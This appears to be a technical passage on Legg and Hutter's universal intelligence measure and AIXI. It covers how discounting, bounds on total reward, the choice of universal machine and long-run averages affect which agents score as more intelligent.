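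Legg and Hutter set quadratic discounting aside for a different reason. They see a simpler and more general solution. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite and determines how much early rewards count relative to late ones. If no environment can give a total reward of more than 1, the sum is finite without a discount. Each environment can then also set the relative weight of early and late rewards, because it determines when its rewards arrive. In Legg and Hutter's words, the rewards have "the temporal preference already factored in".

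In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) describes the bound on total reward as a way to consider a whole space of discount sequences instead of choosing one. He argues that E in effect represents every possible time preference because it contains every reward-summable environment.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) puts the factor γ^k back into the formula to make clear that the sum converges, while noting that Legg and Hutter had built discounting into the rewards. This changes the measure itself, because the same time preference now applies to every environment and γ is again a free parameter.

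### Time preference inside the environment

An environment can contain a discount in its own rewards. For any computable environment ν with rewards r_k between 0 and 1, and any computable sequence of rational discount weights γ_k that add up to at most 1, there is a second environment that works exactly like ν but gives a reward of γ_k r_k in cycle k. Its total reward can't exceed 1, so it belongs to E. If an agent takes the same actions in both environments, its undiscounted value in the second equals its discounted value in ν.

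The second environment needs at most K(ν) + K(γ) + c bits to describe, where K(γ) is the complexity of the discount sequence and c is a constant. So Υ includes every such combination of an environment and a discount, with a weight of at least 2^(−K(ν) − K(γ) − c). An irregular discount takes many more bits to describe than a simple one such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which takes only a few.

The rate at which rewards shrink can change which behaviour is best. In the playground slide example, resting earns 1/16 of what sliding in the same cycle earns, and all rewards halve from one cycle to the next. Suppose instead that rewards are multiplied by f each cycle. If sliding in the current cycle earns 1, climbing now and sliding in the next cycle earns f, while resting in both cycles earns (1 + f)/16. Climbing is better only if f is greater than 1/15. The agent should therefore climb at f = 1/2,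 the value in Legg and Hutter's version, but rest at f = 1/20.

Because the total reward can't exceed 1, an environment that gives rewards forever must make them shrink toward zero. It can give a reward of 0.1 or more at most ten times, and a reward of 0.001 or more at most a thousand times. Legg notes that this is why the environment that rewards an agent for changing its action gives 2^(−k) in cycle k.

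The formal definitions don't quite allow a reward-summable environment to keep giving positive rewards forever. Legg and Hutter say that an environment sends symbols from a finite set. A finite set of possible rewards has a smallest positive reward, so a reward-summable environment could give only a limited number of positive rewards. Their own examples avoid the problem by using all the rational numbers between 0 and 1 as possible rewards.

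Shrinking rewards also make learning harder. In the version of the Two Coins Game where a right guess in cycle k earns 2^(−k), a simple learner might repeat whichever guess has earned the highest average reward so far. Suppose it guesses 2 in cycle 1, both coins land heads, and it earns 1/2. If it first tries guessing 1 in cycle 10, a right guess earns only about 0.001. The average for guessing 2 stays above 0.001 for about 500 attempts, even if that guess never wins again. The learner therefore keeps making the worse guess because it tried that guess earlier. To do well, an agent has to work out how fast the rewards are shrinking and correct for that.

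### No longest horizon

The bound limits the total reward an environment can give, but not when it gives it. For any number m, an environment can give a reward of 1/m for each correct action over m cycles and nothing afterwards. The total is at most 1, and half of the available reward comes in the second half of those cycles, however large m is. Another environment can give nothing until cycle m and then a reward of 1 if all the agent's earlier actions were correct. An agent that never looked more than 1,000 cycles ahead would have no reason to prepare for a reward that first appeared in cycle 1,000,000.

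Υ includes such environments for every m. If μ_m is a version of some game that lasts m cycles and divides each reward by m, the agent's value in μ_m is its average reward per cycle in the undivided game, provided it acts the same way in both. Together, these versions contribute

Σ_m 2^(−K(μ_m)) × (average reward per cycle over m cycles)

to Υ. This is a weighted sum over different lifetimes of the same game. An agent that needs five cycles to spot a bias in the coins has used up half of a ten-cycle game, but only 0.5% of a game with 1,000 cycles. Υ counts the agent's results in all of these versions.

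The weight of a horizon depends on how simply it can be described, so a longer horizon can have more weight than a shorter one. The number 10^100 has a very short description, while a typical 30-digit number takes about 100 bits to describe. On an ordinary universal machine, Υ therefore gives more weight to a game of 10^100 cycles than to the same game with a typical 30-digit number of cycles, although the first is at least 10^70 times as long. The weights add up to at most 1, so the combined weight of all horizons beyond m approaches zero as m increases, but it never reaches zero.

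This removes the need to choose γ, but the mixture of horizons, and so how much the future counts, still depends on the universal machine U. A machine with a built-in instruction to stop giving reward after ten cycles would give shorter descriptions, and so more weight, to environments whose rewards end after ten cycles. Legg suggests choosing a simple machine, and expects the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but he says that nobody had found an elegant way to single one out.

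### Is the bound realistic?

A bound on total reward seems natural for a game like chess, but it is less obvious why it should hold for the universe. In the forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, Alex Altair asks how to remove the bound, which seems to him "a constraint that does not reflect reality", and possibly an infinitely important one. He attributes the bound to AIXI as well as to the measure, but Hutter's AIXI keeps its sums finite with a horizon m_k or a discount sequence, so it doesn't need to limit the environment's total reward.

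One commenter replies that without a bound, the measure might end up comparing infinities, which is the tie between all agents described above. Something therefore has to keep the sums finite, but that doesn't show that a bound on total reward is a realistic assumption.

Legg and Hutter anticipated the objection. They reply that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and that rewards for particular agents are not part of the universe itself. In humans the interpretation is internal, as with the pain of touching something hot. They don't want to give the agent complete control over its rewards, because a perfect agent could then always give itself the maximum. They say a more accurate model would have an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent. The bound would then apply to the goal system. They include the goal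 system in the environment only to keep the model simple.

The reply rebuts the claim that the bound implies something false about the physical world. A universe can last forever and contain an unlimited amount of whatever the agent is supposed to produce, even if the total reward never exceeds 1. For example, the goal system could assign a reward of 2^(−n) to the nth good cycle, whenever it occurs. More good cycles would then always increase the total, and delay would not reduce it.

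But the bound restricts which goals the agent can have. Suppose the agent can choose between three good cycles for certain and a gamble with an even chance of 100 good cycles or one. Under this goal system, the certain option is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8, while the gamble is worth about 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, so the agent takes the three cycles. If every good cycle counted equally, it would choose the gamble, which offers 50.5 good cycles on average.

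Any other bounded goal system that prefers more good cycles to fewer eventually has the same effect. As the total approaches its ceiling, further good cycles add almost nothing, so an agent guaranteed enough good cycles will refuse to trade them for an even gamble between one good cycle and any larger number. Someone who thinks every good year should count as much as the last, without limit, can't express that goal in a reward-summable environment, and moving the bound into the goal system doesn't remove this restriction.

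Altair's objection is therefore stronger as a claim about goals than about physics. For any computable world with rewards between 0 and 1, E contains a version with the same observations and smaller rewards. But E excludes some simple ways of valuing what happens in that world, including adding up a steady reward over an endless life. Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, doesn't rule out such goals. E excludes them because the sum would otherwise diverge.

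Legg and Hutter also suggest applying geometric or harmonic discounting as a simple way to bound an environment's total reward. "Harmonic" must mean near-harmonic or quadratic here, since the harmonic sequence itself isn't summable. This works, but anyone building a goal system for a particular agent would have to choose a discount. Υ can avoid that choice by including all the computable discounts, which a single agent with a single goal can't do.

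### Testing programs for the bound

The definition of E also makes Υ harder to estimate. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) developed a practical test that runs agents on randomly generated programs, each serving as an environment. They point out that there is no practical way to know whether a program will keep total reward within the bound.

No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary environment belongs to E. Suppose an environment runs another program p in the background, one step per cycle, and gives a reward of 0 while p is running and 1 in every cycle after p stops. Its total reward stays within the bound exactly when p never stops. Determining whether an arbitrary environment belongs to E would therefore require determining whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no general procedure can do (this is Alan Turing's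 halting problem). A tester who watches the rewards may see the total pass 1, but can never confirm that it won't.

A tester can impose the bound instead of testing for it, most simply by keeping a running total and cutting off all further reward when it reaches 1. This leaves every environment in E unchanged, but it can make others less useful for comparing agents. Under this rule, the original Two Coins Game rewards only the first right guess. Always guessing 1, always guessing 2 and guessing at random will each eventually be right with probability 1, so all three strategies have the same value, 1. Multiplying the rewards by 2^(−k) instead preserves the order of the three strategies, but it requires the tester to choose a discount.

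Legg and Veness consider geometric discounting for their test. It lets a tester calculate how much reward could still follow and end a trial when that amount is small enough. The bound on total reward gives no such stopping point, since an environment that has given no reward for a million cycles may still give all of it later. Legg and Veness decide against geometric discounting, however, because it gives the least weight to the later cycles, when the agent has probably learned the most. Those cycles take as much computation as the early ones but barely affect the score.

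Legg and Veness settle on trials of a fixed length, limit the size of each reward and do not discount rewards. The tester therefore has to choose the number of cycles. Legg and Veness plot each agent's estimated score against the length of the trial.

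## Can the horizon change which agent counts as more intelligent?

The horizon can change which agent counts as more intelligent. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly settles for a good reward with one that explores first and ends up with a better one. Agent A earns 0.9 per cycle. Agent B earns an average of 0.2 per cycle for 80 cycles, then 1.0 per cycle after that. After 100 cycles, A has earned 90 and B has earned 36, but B is now gaining on A.

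### When exploring pays off

B earns 0.7 less than A in each of the first 80 cycles and 0.1 more in each later cycle. Whatever the discount sequence, B therefore scores higher only if the weight from cycle 81 onwards is more than seven times the weight of the first 80 cycles. In terms of the discount tail, this means

Γ_81/Γ_1 > 7/8

Suppose both agents run for T cycles without discounting. The condition becomes (T − 80)/T > 7/8, so B scores higher if T is greater than 640. B falls 80 × 0.7 = 56 behind while exploring, then gains 0.1 per cycle on A, so it needs another 560 cycles to catch up.

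With geometric discounting, B's normalised value is 0.2 + 0.8γ^80. This exceeds A's 0.9 only if γ is greater than about 0.9983, which corresponds to a time scale 1/(1 − γ) of about 600 cycles. With γ = 0.95, the value Legg and Hutter use to illustrate discounting, B scores only 0.21.

| Scoring rule | A's score | B's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount, 100 cycles | 0.9 | 0.36 | A |
| No discount, 640 cycles | 0.9 | 0.90 | Tie |
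| No discount, 1,000 cycles | 0.9 | 0.94 | B |
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.21 | A |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.56 | A |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.94 | B |
| Quadratic, from cycle 1 | 0.9 | 0.21 | A |
| Quadratic, from cycle 71 | 0.9 | 0.901 | B |

The agents behave the same way in every row, so only the scoring rule changes the winner.

### A growing horizon, judged from birth

Under quadratic discounting, with weights 1/(k(k + 1)), B scores 0.2 + 0.8/81, or about 0.21, slightly less than under geometric discounting with γ = 0.95. B's score is this low even though the horizon keeps growing with the agent's age, because half of the weight falls on cycle 1, 90% on the first nine cycles, and only 1/81 on the cycles in which B outperforms A.

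A would win under this rule even if B needed only one cycle to explore. B would then earn 0.2 on half the weight and 1.0 on the other half, for a score of 0.6.

The result changes if scoring starts later. If it starts at cycle k, for k up to 81, a fraction k/81 of the remaining weight falls after the exploration phase, so B's value is 0.2 + 0.8k/81. This first exceeds 0.9 at k = 71, when B still has ten poor cycles ahead but the horizon is 71 cycles long. Under the geometric rule with γ = 0.95, B scores higher only from cycle 79, when two poor cycles remain.

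A horizon that grows with age therefore makes an old agent far-sighted, but a score taken at birth hardly registers this.

Even the effective horizon at cycle 1 doesn't determine which agent scores higher. A geometric discount favours B once its half-weight horizon exceeds about 415 cycles. A power discount k^(−β) favours B from cycle 1 only if β is below about 1.027, where its half-weight horizon is already tens of billions of cycles. The horizon must be this long because the power discount combines heavy weights on the first few cycles with a very long tail.

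One could avoid the problem by scoring agents later. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, suggests using the value at a later time step, or even its limit as time goes to infinity, because an intelligent agent generally needs time to learn a new environment. But he also points out that learning quickly is part of intelligence, and a score taken at the first step rewards it. In the limit, B would beat A by 1.0 to 0.9 even if B had explored for 80 million cycles instead of 80.

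### From one environment to all of them

Adding up scores over all environments doesn't remove the effect of the horizon. Suppose the scorer applies the same discount in every environment. Let R_k(π) be the average reward that policy π earns in cycle k, with each environment weighted by 2^(−K(μ)). The order of the two sums can be swapped, so the total score is

(γ_1 R_1(π) + γ_2 R_2(π) + γ_3 R_3(π) + …)/Γ_1

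If each of two agents has the higher R_k in some cycle, a discount can rank either one first by putting nearly all its weight on a cycle where that agent leads. If one agent's R_k is at least as high as the other's in every cycle, no discount can put the other ahead. The choice of horizon therefore matters most when comparing a fast learner with a slower one that eventually does better.

Legg and Hutter's Υ has no shared discount, since each environment sets the timing of its own rewards. But the same conflict arises between environments. Suppose A and B produce their usual reward streams in some task, and Υ includes versions of the task that last n cycles and divide every reward by n. A scores higher in versions shorter than 640 cycles, and B scores higher in longer ones. A leads by 0.7 in every version of up to 80 cycles, while B's lead is always less than 0.1. B can therefore score higher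 across these versions only if those longer than 640 cycles have more than seven times the combined weight of those with up to 80 cycles.

The universal machine determines whether they do. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) argue that an environment with a bounded total reward will typically give most of it in the first interactions, because postponing a large share generally takes a longer description. Agents would then be "very hasty", trying to collect rewards before they run out. There are exceptions, because some very long delays have short descriptions. Still, the argument suggests that removing the discount from the formula doesn't make the score neutral between A and B.

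### A few environments decide most of the score

Hibbard points out that, on any universal machine, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part ε of an agent's score. The weights of all environments add up to at most 1, so there is always a finite set of environments that leaves the rest with a combined weight below ε. An agent's value in any environment is at most 1, so the remaining environments add less than ε to its score.

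Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give a rough example in which about 16 environments, with complexities of 4 bits or less, hold about 95% of the weight. Most practical machines would need more than 4 bits to describe an interesting environment, so the number of environments holding most of the weight would be larger, but still finite.

If the scorer also applied a quadratic discount, the first nine cycles of those 16 environments would account for about 86% of the maximum score (0.95 × 0.90). An agent can't learn much in nine cycles. Hibbard warns that lucky early actions in simple environments may count for more than good choices in very difficult ones.

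He also notes that agents need more time to learn more complex environments. If every environment uses the same time weights, even the best agents will earn almost no reward in very complex environments, because most of the weight falls on the period before they learn what to do. He therefore suggests using different time weights for different environments. Υ already permits this, since an environment can delay its rewards, but its definition doesn't require complex environments to give their rewards later.

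Hibbard's alternative uses finite-state machines as environments, each with a fixed number of internal states. Larger machines can have longer time limits and different time weights. In one version, no environment ever returns to an earlier state, and all environments with the same number of states have equal weight. Hibbard proves that every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards, which is 1/2 if the possible rewards are 0 and 1.

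For every environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, there is an equally weighted one that is identical except that it gives 0 there. The agent reaches each state at most once, so it can't work out from what it has seen so far which of the two it is in. This holds in every cycle, so the time weights make no difference. The horizon can change the ranking of agents only if the weighting of environments lets the agents learn something useful from the past.

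### An environment built to defeat AIXI

Hibbard shows that a badly chosen universal machine can let one environment dominate the score. Given any environment μ and an ordinary machine U, he builds a new machine that runs μ when its program is the single bit 1. Programs that start with between one and n zeros followed by a 1 never halt. To run any other environment, the new machine needs n + 1 zeros followed by a program for U. The environment μ therefore has weight 1/2, and all the others together have a weight below 2^(−n), so every agent's score is almost exactly half its value in μ.

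A single environment makes a poor intelligence test, however complicated it is. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) proves that for any agent in a deterministic environment, another agent can earn the same total reward while ignoring all observations and rewards. The second agent repeats the sequence of actions that the first would take there.

For any number n, Hibbard then chooses an environment containing a finite table of how AIXI would act in its first n cycles. The environment uses this table to give AIXI a reward of 0 in each of those cycles, while giving a specially designed rival a reward of 1. Because the table is finite, the environment is computable even though AIXI is not.

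With quadratic discounting, n = 9 is enough to keep AIXI's value in this environment to at most 0.1, while its rival's is at least 0.9. On a machine that gives the environment weight 1/2, AIXI scores at most slightly more than 0.05 and the rival at least 0.45. A longer horizon doesn't prevent this, since the environment can use a longer table. With γ = 0.999, the table would have to cover about 2,300 cycles to include 90% of the weight, but the new machine would still run the environment from a one-bit program.

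The result is consistent with AIXI's maximal score, because this AIXI uses the old machine and the measure uses the new one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* confirms that AIXI has the highest possible score when both use the same machine. The discounts have to match too. If an AIXI with γ = 0.95 knew it could have either A's or B's rewards, it would choose A's, even though B's have a higher value at γ = 0.999.

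### How much more can the universal machine change?

Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI can fail even without heavy weights on the early cycles. They keep each reward between 0 and 1 and apply one summable discount to all environments, instead of bounding the undiscounted total reward as Legg and Hutter do.

One example uses an environment like Hutter's, where the first action fixes all the rewards. They are all 0 if the agent starts with AIXI's first action and all 1 otherwise. If this environment has weight 1 − ε, AIXI scores at most ε, while an agent that starts differently scores at least 1 − ε. The discount doesn't affect these bounds, because the environment's rewards are either all 0 or all 1.

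Changing the horizon can reverse the order of two agents only if each of them leads at some point, but changing the machine can reverse it even if one agent leads in every cycle on the original machine. Leike and Hutter show that whenever two policies first choose different actions after the same history, some computable environment reproduces that history and then rewards only one of the two actions. If a machine gives this environment enough weight, the agent that chose the rewarded action comes out ahead.

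With a finite lifetime, the choice of machine can make every agent equally intelligent. Suppose the discount is zero after cycle m and there are two possible actions. Leike and Hutter construct a machine whose programs begin with m extra bits, each of which determines whether the machine swaps the agent's action in one cycle for the other action. All combinations of bits have the same weight, so the environment in effect receives a uniformly random action whatever the agent chooses. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI has no reason to prefer any action.

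This "indifference prior" depends on knowing m in advance. If the agent's lifetime increases but the machine stays the same, the agent's later actions can affect its rewards and the proof no longer applies. With a discount that never reaches zero, the same construction equalises only the first m cycles. Scores can then differ by at most Γ_{m+1}/Γ_1, which is 1% for a quadratic discount and m = 99.

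With an infinite horizon, Leike and Hutter use a "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy π, they construct an environment that behaves like the universal mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The dogmatic prior gives this environment weight 1/2 and the original mixture weight ε/2.

If AIXI departs from π, it can expect at most ε/(1 + ε), because it believes it will probably never earn anything again. It therefore keeps following π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. With ε = 0.01, it would follow a policy worth 0.02 even if a much better one were available. Following π never corrects the belief, because the agent's observations are the same whether or not departing would end its rewards.

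Leike and Hutter conclude that for any computable policy, some universal machine makes AIXI's value differ from that policy's by less than any chosen amount in every environment. This holds for infinite horizons because the discount is summable, so the remaining weight eventually becomes negligible and the prior only has to control AIXI's actions until then. If the lifetime is finite, then for any policy some universal machine makes AIXI follow it exactly until the end of its life.

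An AIXI built on a badly chosen universal machine can score close to the minimum on an ordinary version of the universal intelligence measure. A policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum if the measure's own universal machine is chosen to favor it.

The horizon can still affect whether the threat of zero reward works. Leike and Hutter give the example of predicting a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half right. If AIXI looks only one cycle ahead, it chooses the other bit once it has learned that the policy's next prediction is wrong, because it expects almost no reward from obeying. If it looked three cycles ahead, disobeying would always put the reward for a correct prediction at risk.

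The lemma used to show that a prior can control AIXI through its early actions also shows that a lookup table can imitate AIXI. If two policies agree for the first k cycles, their values differ by at most Γ_{k+1}/Γ_1 in any environment. Under quadratic discounting, a table of AIXI's responses for the first 99 cycles would score within 0.01 of AIXI. The table would be too large to build in practice, but it would need no ability to learn after cycle 99. Υ without a discount has no such guarantee, because for any k, an environment can give all its reward after cycle k.

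Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but a simple rule can't easily exclude them. One could require a short program for running the ordinary machine on the new one, but Leike and Hutter show that this program needs at most 7 bits for a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, so the rule would not exclude that machine. One could also require a short program for running the new machine on the ordinary one, but this only moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary machine.

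*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) takes a more favourable view of the dependence on the machine, suggesting that it could reflect the existence of many kinds of intelligence. One could measure chess intelligence, for example, by choosing a machine on which chess-related environments are easy to program. Similarly, a short horizon could measure quick learning and a long one eventual performance. But treating the machine and the horizon this way would not give the single ranking that Legg and Hutter wanted.

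### Trials of fixed length

The proofs show what the worst machines can do, but not how much the machine or the horizon matters in an ordinary test. Experiments by Legg and Veness give some evidence of how much they matter. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), uses undiscounted trials of a fixed length so that later cycles count in full.

The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) test generates its environments as programs in a slightly extended version of BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. Each reward lies between −100 and +100. The test runs every program twice, once with the signs of its rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

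Legg and Veness compared agents in trials of up to 100,000 cycles. Agent B's slow start would hardly matter over that length, as its average reward would be 0.999. The agents they tested were:

- Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations.
- Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action from experience.
- MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI that builds a more complex model of its environment.

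At 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected, with Freq last and MC-AIXI first. In shorter trials, all the agents' scores fell because they had less time to learn. The other agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI's rank changed. Legg and Veness attribute this to its complex model, which seems slow to learn but is ultimately the most powerful. Their first attempts to modify MC-AIXI to do equally well in shorter trials failed.

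This reversal is like the one between A and B, but with working programs and thousands of environments. Legg and Veness also tried discounting and found results consistent with those from shorter undiscounted trials.

In these experiments, changing the universal machine affected the ranking of agents less than changing the length of the trial did. Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on the machine's tape, swapped the order of observations and rewards, and raised the limit on computation per cycle. The results stayed qualitatively the same, although agents took longer to learn when there were more symbols. But these were minor variations on a single machine, and Legg and Veness say that tests on other machines are needed.

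Legg and Veness say that tests longer than 100,000 cycles may be needed to find out whether the more complicated agents had reached their highest scores. In a separate experiment with trials of 50,000 cycles, they increased the amount of past context MC-AIXI used in its predictions. Its score seemed to level off at a context depth of 8, though the margins of error were too wide to be sure. They suggest that greater depth may help only in longer trials.

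## Can an agent look infinitely far ahead without discounting?

Stopping an agent after a fixed number of cycles requires choosing that number, and a discount sequence introduces its own time scale. Hutter wanted AIXI to have no free parameters, so he looked for a way to let the agent plan over an infinite future in which every reward counts equally.

### Letting the last cycle go to infinity

One could try to remove the last cycle m from AIXI's action rule by computing the best action for m = 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on until the action stops changing. This works in the Two Coins Game, where m makes no difference once the agent knows the coins.

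In other environments, the best first action keeps changing as the horizon m grows. Suppose the agent first chooses between going left and going right. Left earns 1 in every even cycle. Right earns 1/2 in cycle 2 and 1 in every odd cycle after that. From m = 2 onwards, left's total reward is 1/2 higher when m is even, and right's is 1/2 higher when m is odd.

Hutter gives a construction that produces an action even in such cases. For a given cycle and history, let y(m) be the action AIXI takes if its last cycle is m, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. Then collect the actions for this last cycle and all later ones:

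Y(m) = { y(m), y(m + 1), y(m + 2), … }

Increasing m can remove actions from this set but never add any, and the set is never empty. If the agent has finitely many possible actions, the set can shrink only finitely many times, so at least one action stays in it for every m. The surviving actions are those that are best for arbitrarily late last cycles, and the agent may take any of them. In the example, both left and right survive. If y(m) settles on one action, only that action survives.

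The number of actions has to be finite. If the agent could name any whole number, and the best number to name were always m itself, then Y(m) would contain m and all larger numbers. Every number would eventually drop out, leaving none.

The construction doesn't require the total reward to converge. In the example, the total grows without limit whichever way the agent goes.

### The worker who never takes a holiday

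Hutter then shows that this construction can lead to the worst possible behaviour. In his example, an agent that works for √l days in a row can then take l days of holiday, so working twice as long gives it a holiday four times as long. The agent receives a reward of 0 for each day of work and 1 for each day of holiday.

If the agent lives for m days, its best plan is to work for the first s days and spend the remaining s² days on holiday, where s + s² = m. Its total reward is

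s² = m + 1/2 − √(m + 1/4)

With a lifetime of 110 days, the agent works for 10 days and earns a reward of 100. Alternating between two days of work and four days of holiday would earn only 72. With a lifetime of 1,001,000 days, the best plan is 1,000 days of work followed by a million days of holiday.

As the lifetime increases, the average reward per day approaches 1, but the holiday also starts later. On any given day, working is the best action if the lifetime is long enough. "Work" is therefore the only action that survives on each day in Hutter's construction, so the immortal agent works forever and earns nothing.

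The best action settles as m increases, so a more careful definition of the limit wouldn't help. An agent that knows the rule from the start makes the same mistake, so ignorance of the rule isn't the cause. Hutter expects AIXI to discover the rule after some exploration and then behave the same way.

An immortal agent could do much better by working for 1 day and taking 1 off, then working for 2 and taking 4 off, then working for 3 and taking 9 off, and so on. After ten rounds, it would have had 385 of 440 days off. After a hundred rounds, the share would be 98.5%. This isn't the best plan for most finite lifetimes, so planning for a finite lifetime and then letting the lifetime grow doesn't produce this plan.

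Hutter's 2006 paper on discounting gives a simpler example, the earlier game of growing offers with a first offer of 0. An agent that switches from one action to another in cycle k receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k. If the last cycle is m, the agent should switch in cycle m, so as m goes to infinity it never switches.

An immortal agent has no best policy in this game. It can earn a total reward as close to 1 as it likes, but it could always have earned more by waiting another cycle. The total reward never exceeds 1, so the game belongs to Legg and Hutter's set of environments E. Their bound on total reward therefore doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists.

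As in the earlier game, geometric discounting restores a best moment to switch. Waiting from cycle k to cycle k + 1 pays only if

γ · k/(k + 1) > (k − 1)/k, which simplifies to γ > 1 − 1/k²

For γ = 0.95, this first fails at k = 5, so the agent switches then and receives 4/5. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a thesis on agents whose environments can depend on the whole history, notes that geometric discounting guarantees an optimal policy if the agent has finitely many actions. This is because discounted value is continuous, meaning that two policies that agree for long enough have nearly the same value.

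The worker also takes holidays again under geometric discounting. If it repeats the same round forever, the best choice at γ = 0.95 is five days of work followed by 25 days of holiday. Its average reward is 5/6 per day, though a long-run average of 1 is possible.

### Scoring by the long-run average

The plan with growing rounds does well by a different standard, the average reward per cycle over an infinite future:

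U = limit of (r_1 + … + r_m)/m as m → ∞

An agent that works forever gets a long-run average reward of 0, while one that follows the growing rounds gets an average of 1. The average requires no discount and can't exceed the largest possible single reward.

However, the average reward may never converge. Suppose the rewards come in runs that double in length: 1, 00, 1111, 00000000, and so on. The average is exactly 1/3 at the end of every run of 0s but approaches 2/3 at the ends of the runs of 1s, so it has no limit.

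One solution is to use the lower limit of the average, which is the lowest level that the average keeps approaching, however long one waits. In this example it is 1/3. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* notes that this makes the long-run average well defined in all environments with bounded rewards, but calls it a "cheap trick" and questions whether it ranks policies meaningfully.

There is reason to doubt that maximising average reward lets an agent look infinitely far ahead without discounting. An agent that earns a steady 0.4 beats one with the doubling runs if we compare the lower limits of their average rewards (0.4 to 1/3), but loses if we compare the upper limits (0.4 to 2/3). The goal of maximising average reward gives no reason to prefer either limit.

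Still, one could build an intelligence score on the lower limit:

Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) U^π_μ

Here U^π_μ is the expected lower limit of policy π's average reward in environment μ, and the sum covers all computable environments with rewards between 0 and 1. Every score lies between 0 and 1, even though total reward has no bound. An environment that always gives a reward of 1 adds the same finite amount to every agent's score, instead of making all the scores infinite. In the endless Two Coins Game, always guessing 1, always guessing 2 and guessing at random again have values of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/3, respectively.

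The scorer has to find the lower limit in each history before averaging over histories. Suppose a fair coin determines whether an agent gets the doubling runs or the same sequence with 0s and 1s exchanged. The lower limit is 1/3 in both histories, so its expected value is 1/3. But the expected reward is 1/2 in every cycle, so averaging over histories first would give 1/2. If the scorer averaged first, the value of a mixture of environments would no longer equal the weighted sum of their separate values, which is the property that connects Υ to AIXI.

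### What the average ignores

A long-run average doesn't depend on the rewards from any finite number of cycles. Hutter points out that an agent can follow an arbitrary policy for the first k cycles and an optimal one afterwards without lowering its average, at least in environments where the early cycles have no lasting effect. This holds for any finite k, so the average doesn't measure how quickly an agent learns.

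An agent can fail infinitely many times without lowering its long-run average reward, if the failures become rare enough. An agent that earns 0 in cycles 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 1 in all others, has failed only about √m times by cycle m, so its average reward approaches 1.

Early mistakes still count if they are irreversible. In Hutter's example, the first action determines whether all later rewards are 1 or 0, so the long-run average is also 1 or 0. The score would penalise an agent that falls into such a trap, but not one that takes a million years to learn something, if the delay does no lasting harm.

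Maximising the average also gives an agent no reason to act now rather than later. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0 in each cycle until it presses a button, and 1 in every cycle after that. Pressing the button now and pressing it in the next cycle both give a long-run average of 1, so the agent may choose to wait. If it breaks this tie in favour of waiting in every cycle, it never presses the button and its actual average is 0, even though each of its plans had an average of 1.

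Tasks with a limited total reward contribute nothing to a score based on long-run averages. In the game with a single reward of (k − 1)/k, every policy has a long-run average of 0. The same holds in every environment in E, because a total of at most 1 over m cycles gives an average of at most 1/m. If Υ dropped the bound on total reward and used long-run averages instead, none of the environments it now uses would affect the score.

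A tester can avoid these extremes by averaging over a long, finite trial, as Legg and Veness do, but then has to choose the trial's length.

### Differential gain

If two policies have the same long-run average, one can still compare how much reward each loses on the way. The differential gain of a policy with long-run average U is the limit of

(r_1 − U) + (r_2 − U) + … + (r_m − U)

as m goes to infinity. Agent B from the previous section, which earns 0.2 for 80 cycles and 1.0 afterwards, has a differential gain of 80 × (0.2 − 1) = −64. If it needed only ten cycles to explore, its differential gain would be −8. This restores the penalty for learning slowly.

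The method works best in Markov decision processes, where the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Hutter mentions the case with a single recurrent class, where the agent ends up moving among the same set of states wherever it starts.

In more general environments, the differential gain can be infinite. Hutter accepts this because infinite gains can still be ordered. But policies with the same infinite gain are tied, even if the gap between their total rewards keeps growing. Suppose one worker uses the growing rounds described above, while another works for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on days and takes the square of each number of days as holiday. Both have a long-run average of 1 and a differential gain of minus infinity, because the number of days they lose to work grows without limit. After 1.4 million days, the first has worked for about 13,000 days and the second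 for about 2,000.

Hutter's main objection is that the differential gain may not exist. Suppose the rewards come in runs, each one reward longer than the last: 1, 00, 111, 0000 and so on. The long-run average is 1/2, but the sum of the differences from 1/2 swings more and more widely, without limit. At the ends of successive runs it is 1/2, −1/2, 1, −1, 3/2, −3/2 and so on. Even for the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the sum alternates between 1/2 and 0, though averaging those sums gives a usable value of 1/4.

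### Bringing the discount factor close to 1

Another approach is to use geometric discounting and let γ approach 1, so that the weights become nearly equal. Hutter notes that for any γ below 1, an agent choosing between slot machines with unknown odds can settle permanently on an inferior machine. It stops exploring once further exploration no longer seems worth the discounted reward it would give up, and by then it may have dismissed the best machine. A higher γ reduces this problem.

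In the limit as γ approaches 1, however, the agent can become lazy again. In the game with a single reward, the agent switches in the first cycle k for which 1/k² is no greater than 1 − γ. This is cycle 5 for γ = 0.95, cycle 32 for γ = 0.999 and cycle 317 for γ = 0.99999. The reward gets closer to 1 as γ increases, but the limiting policy never switches and so earns nothing.

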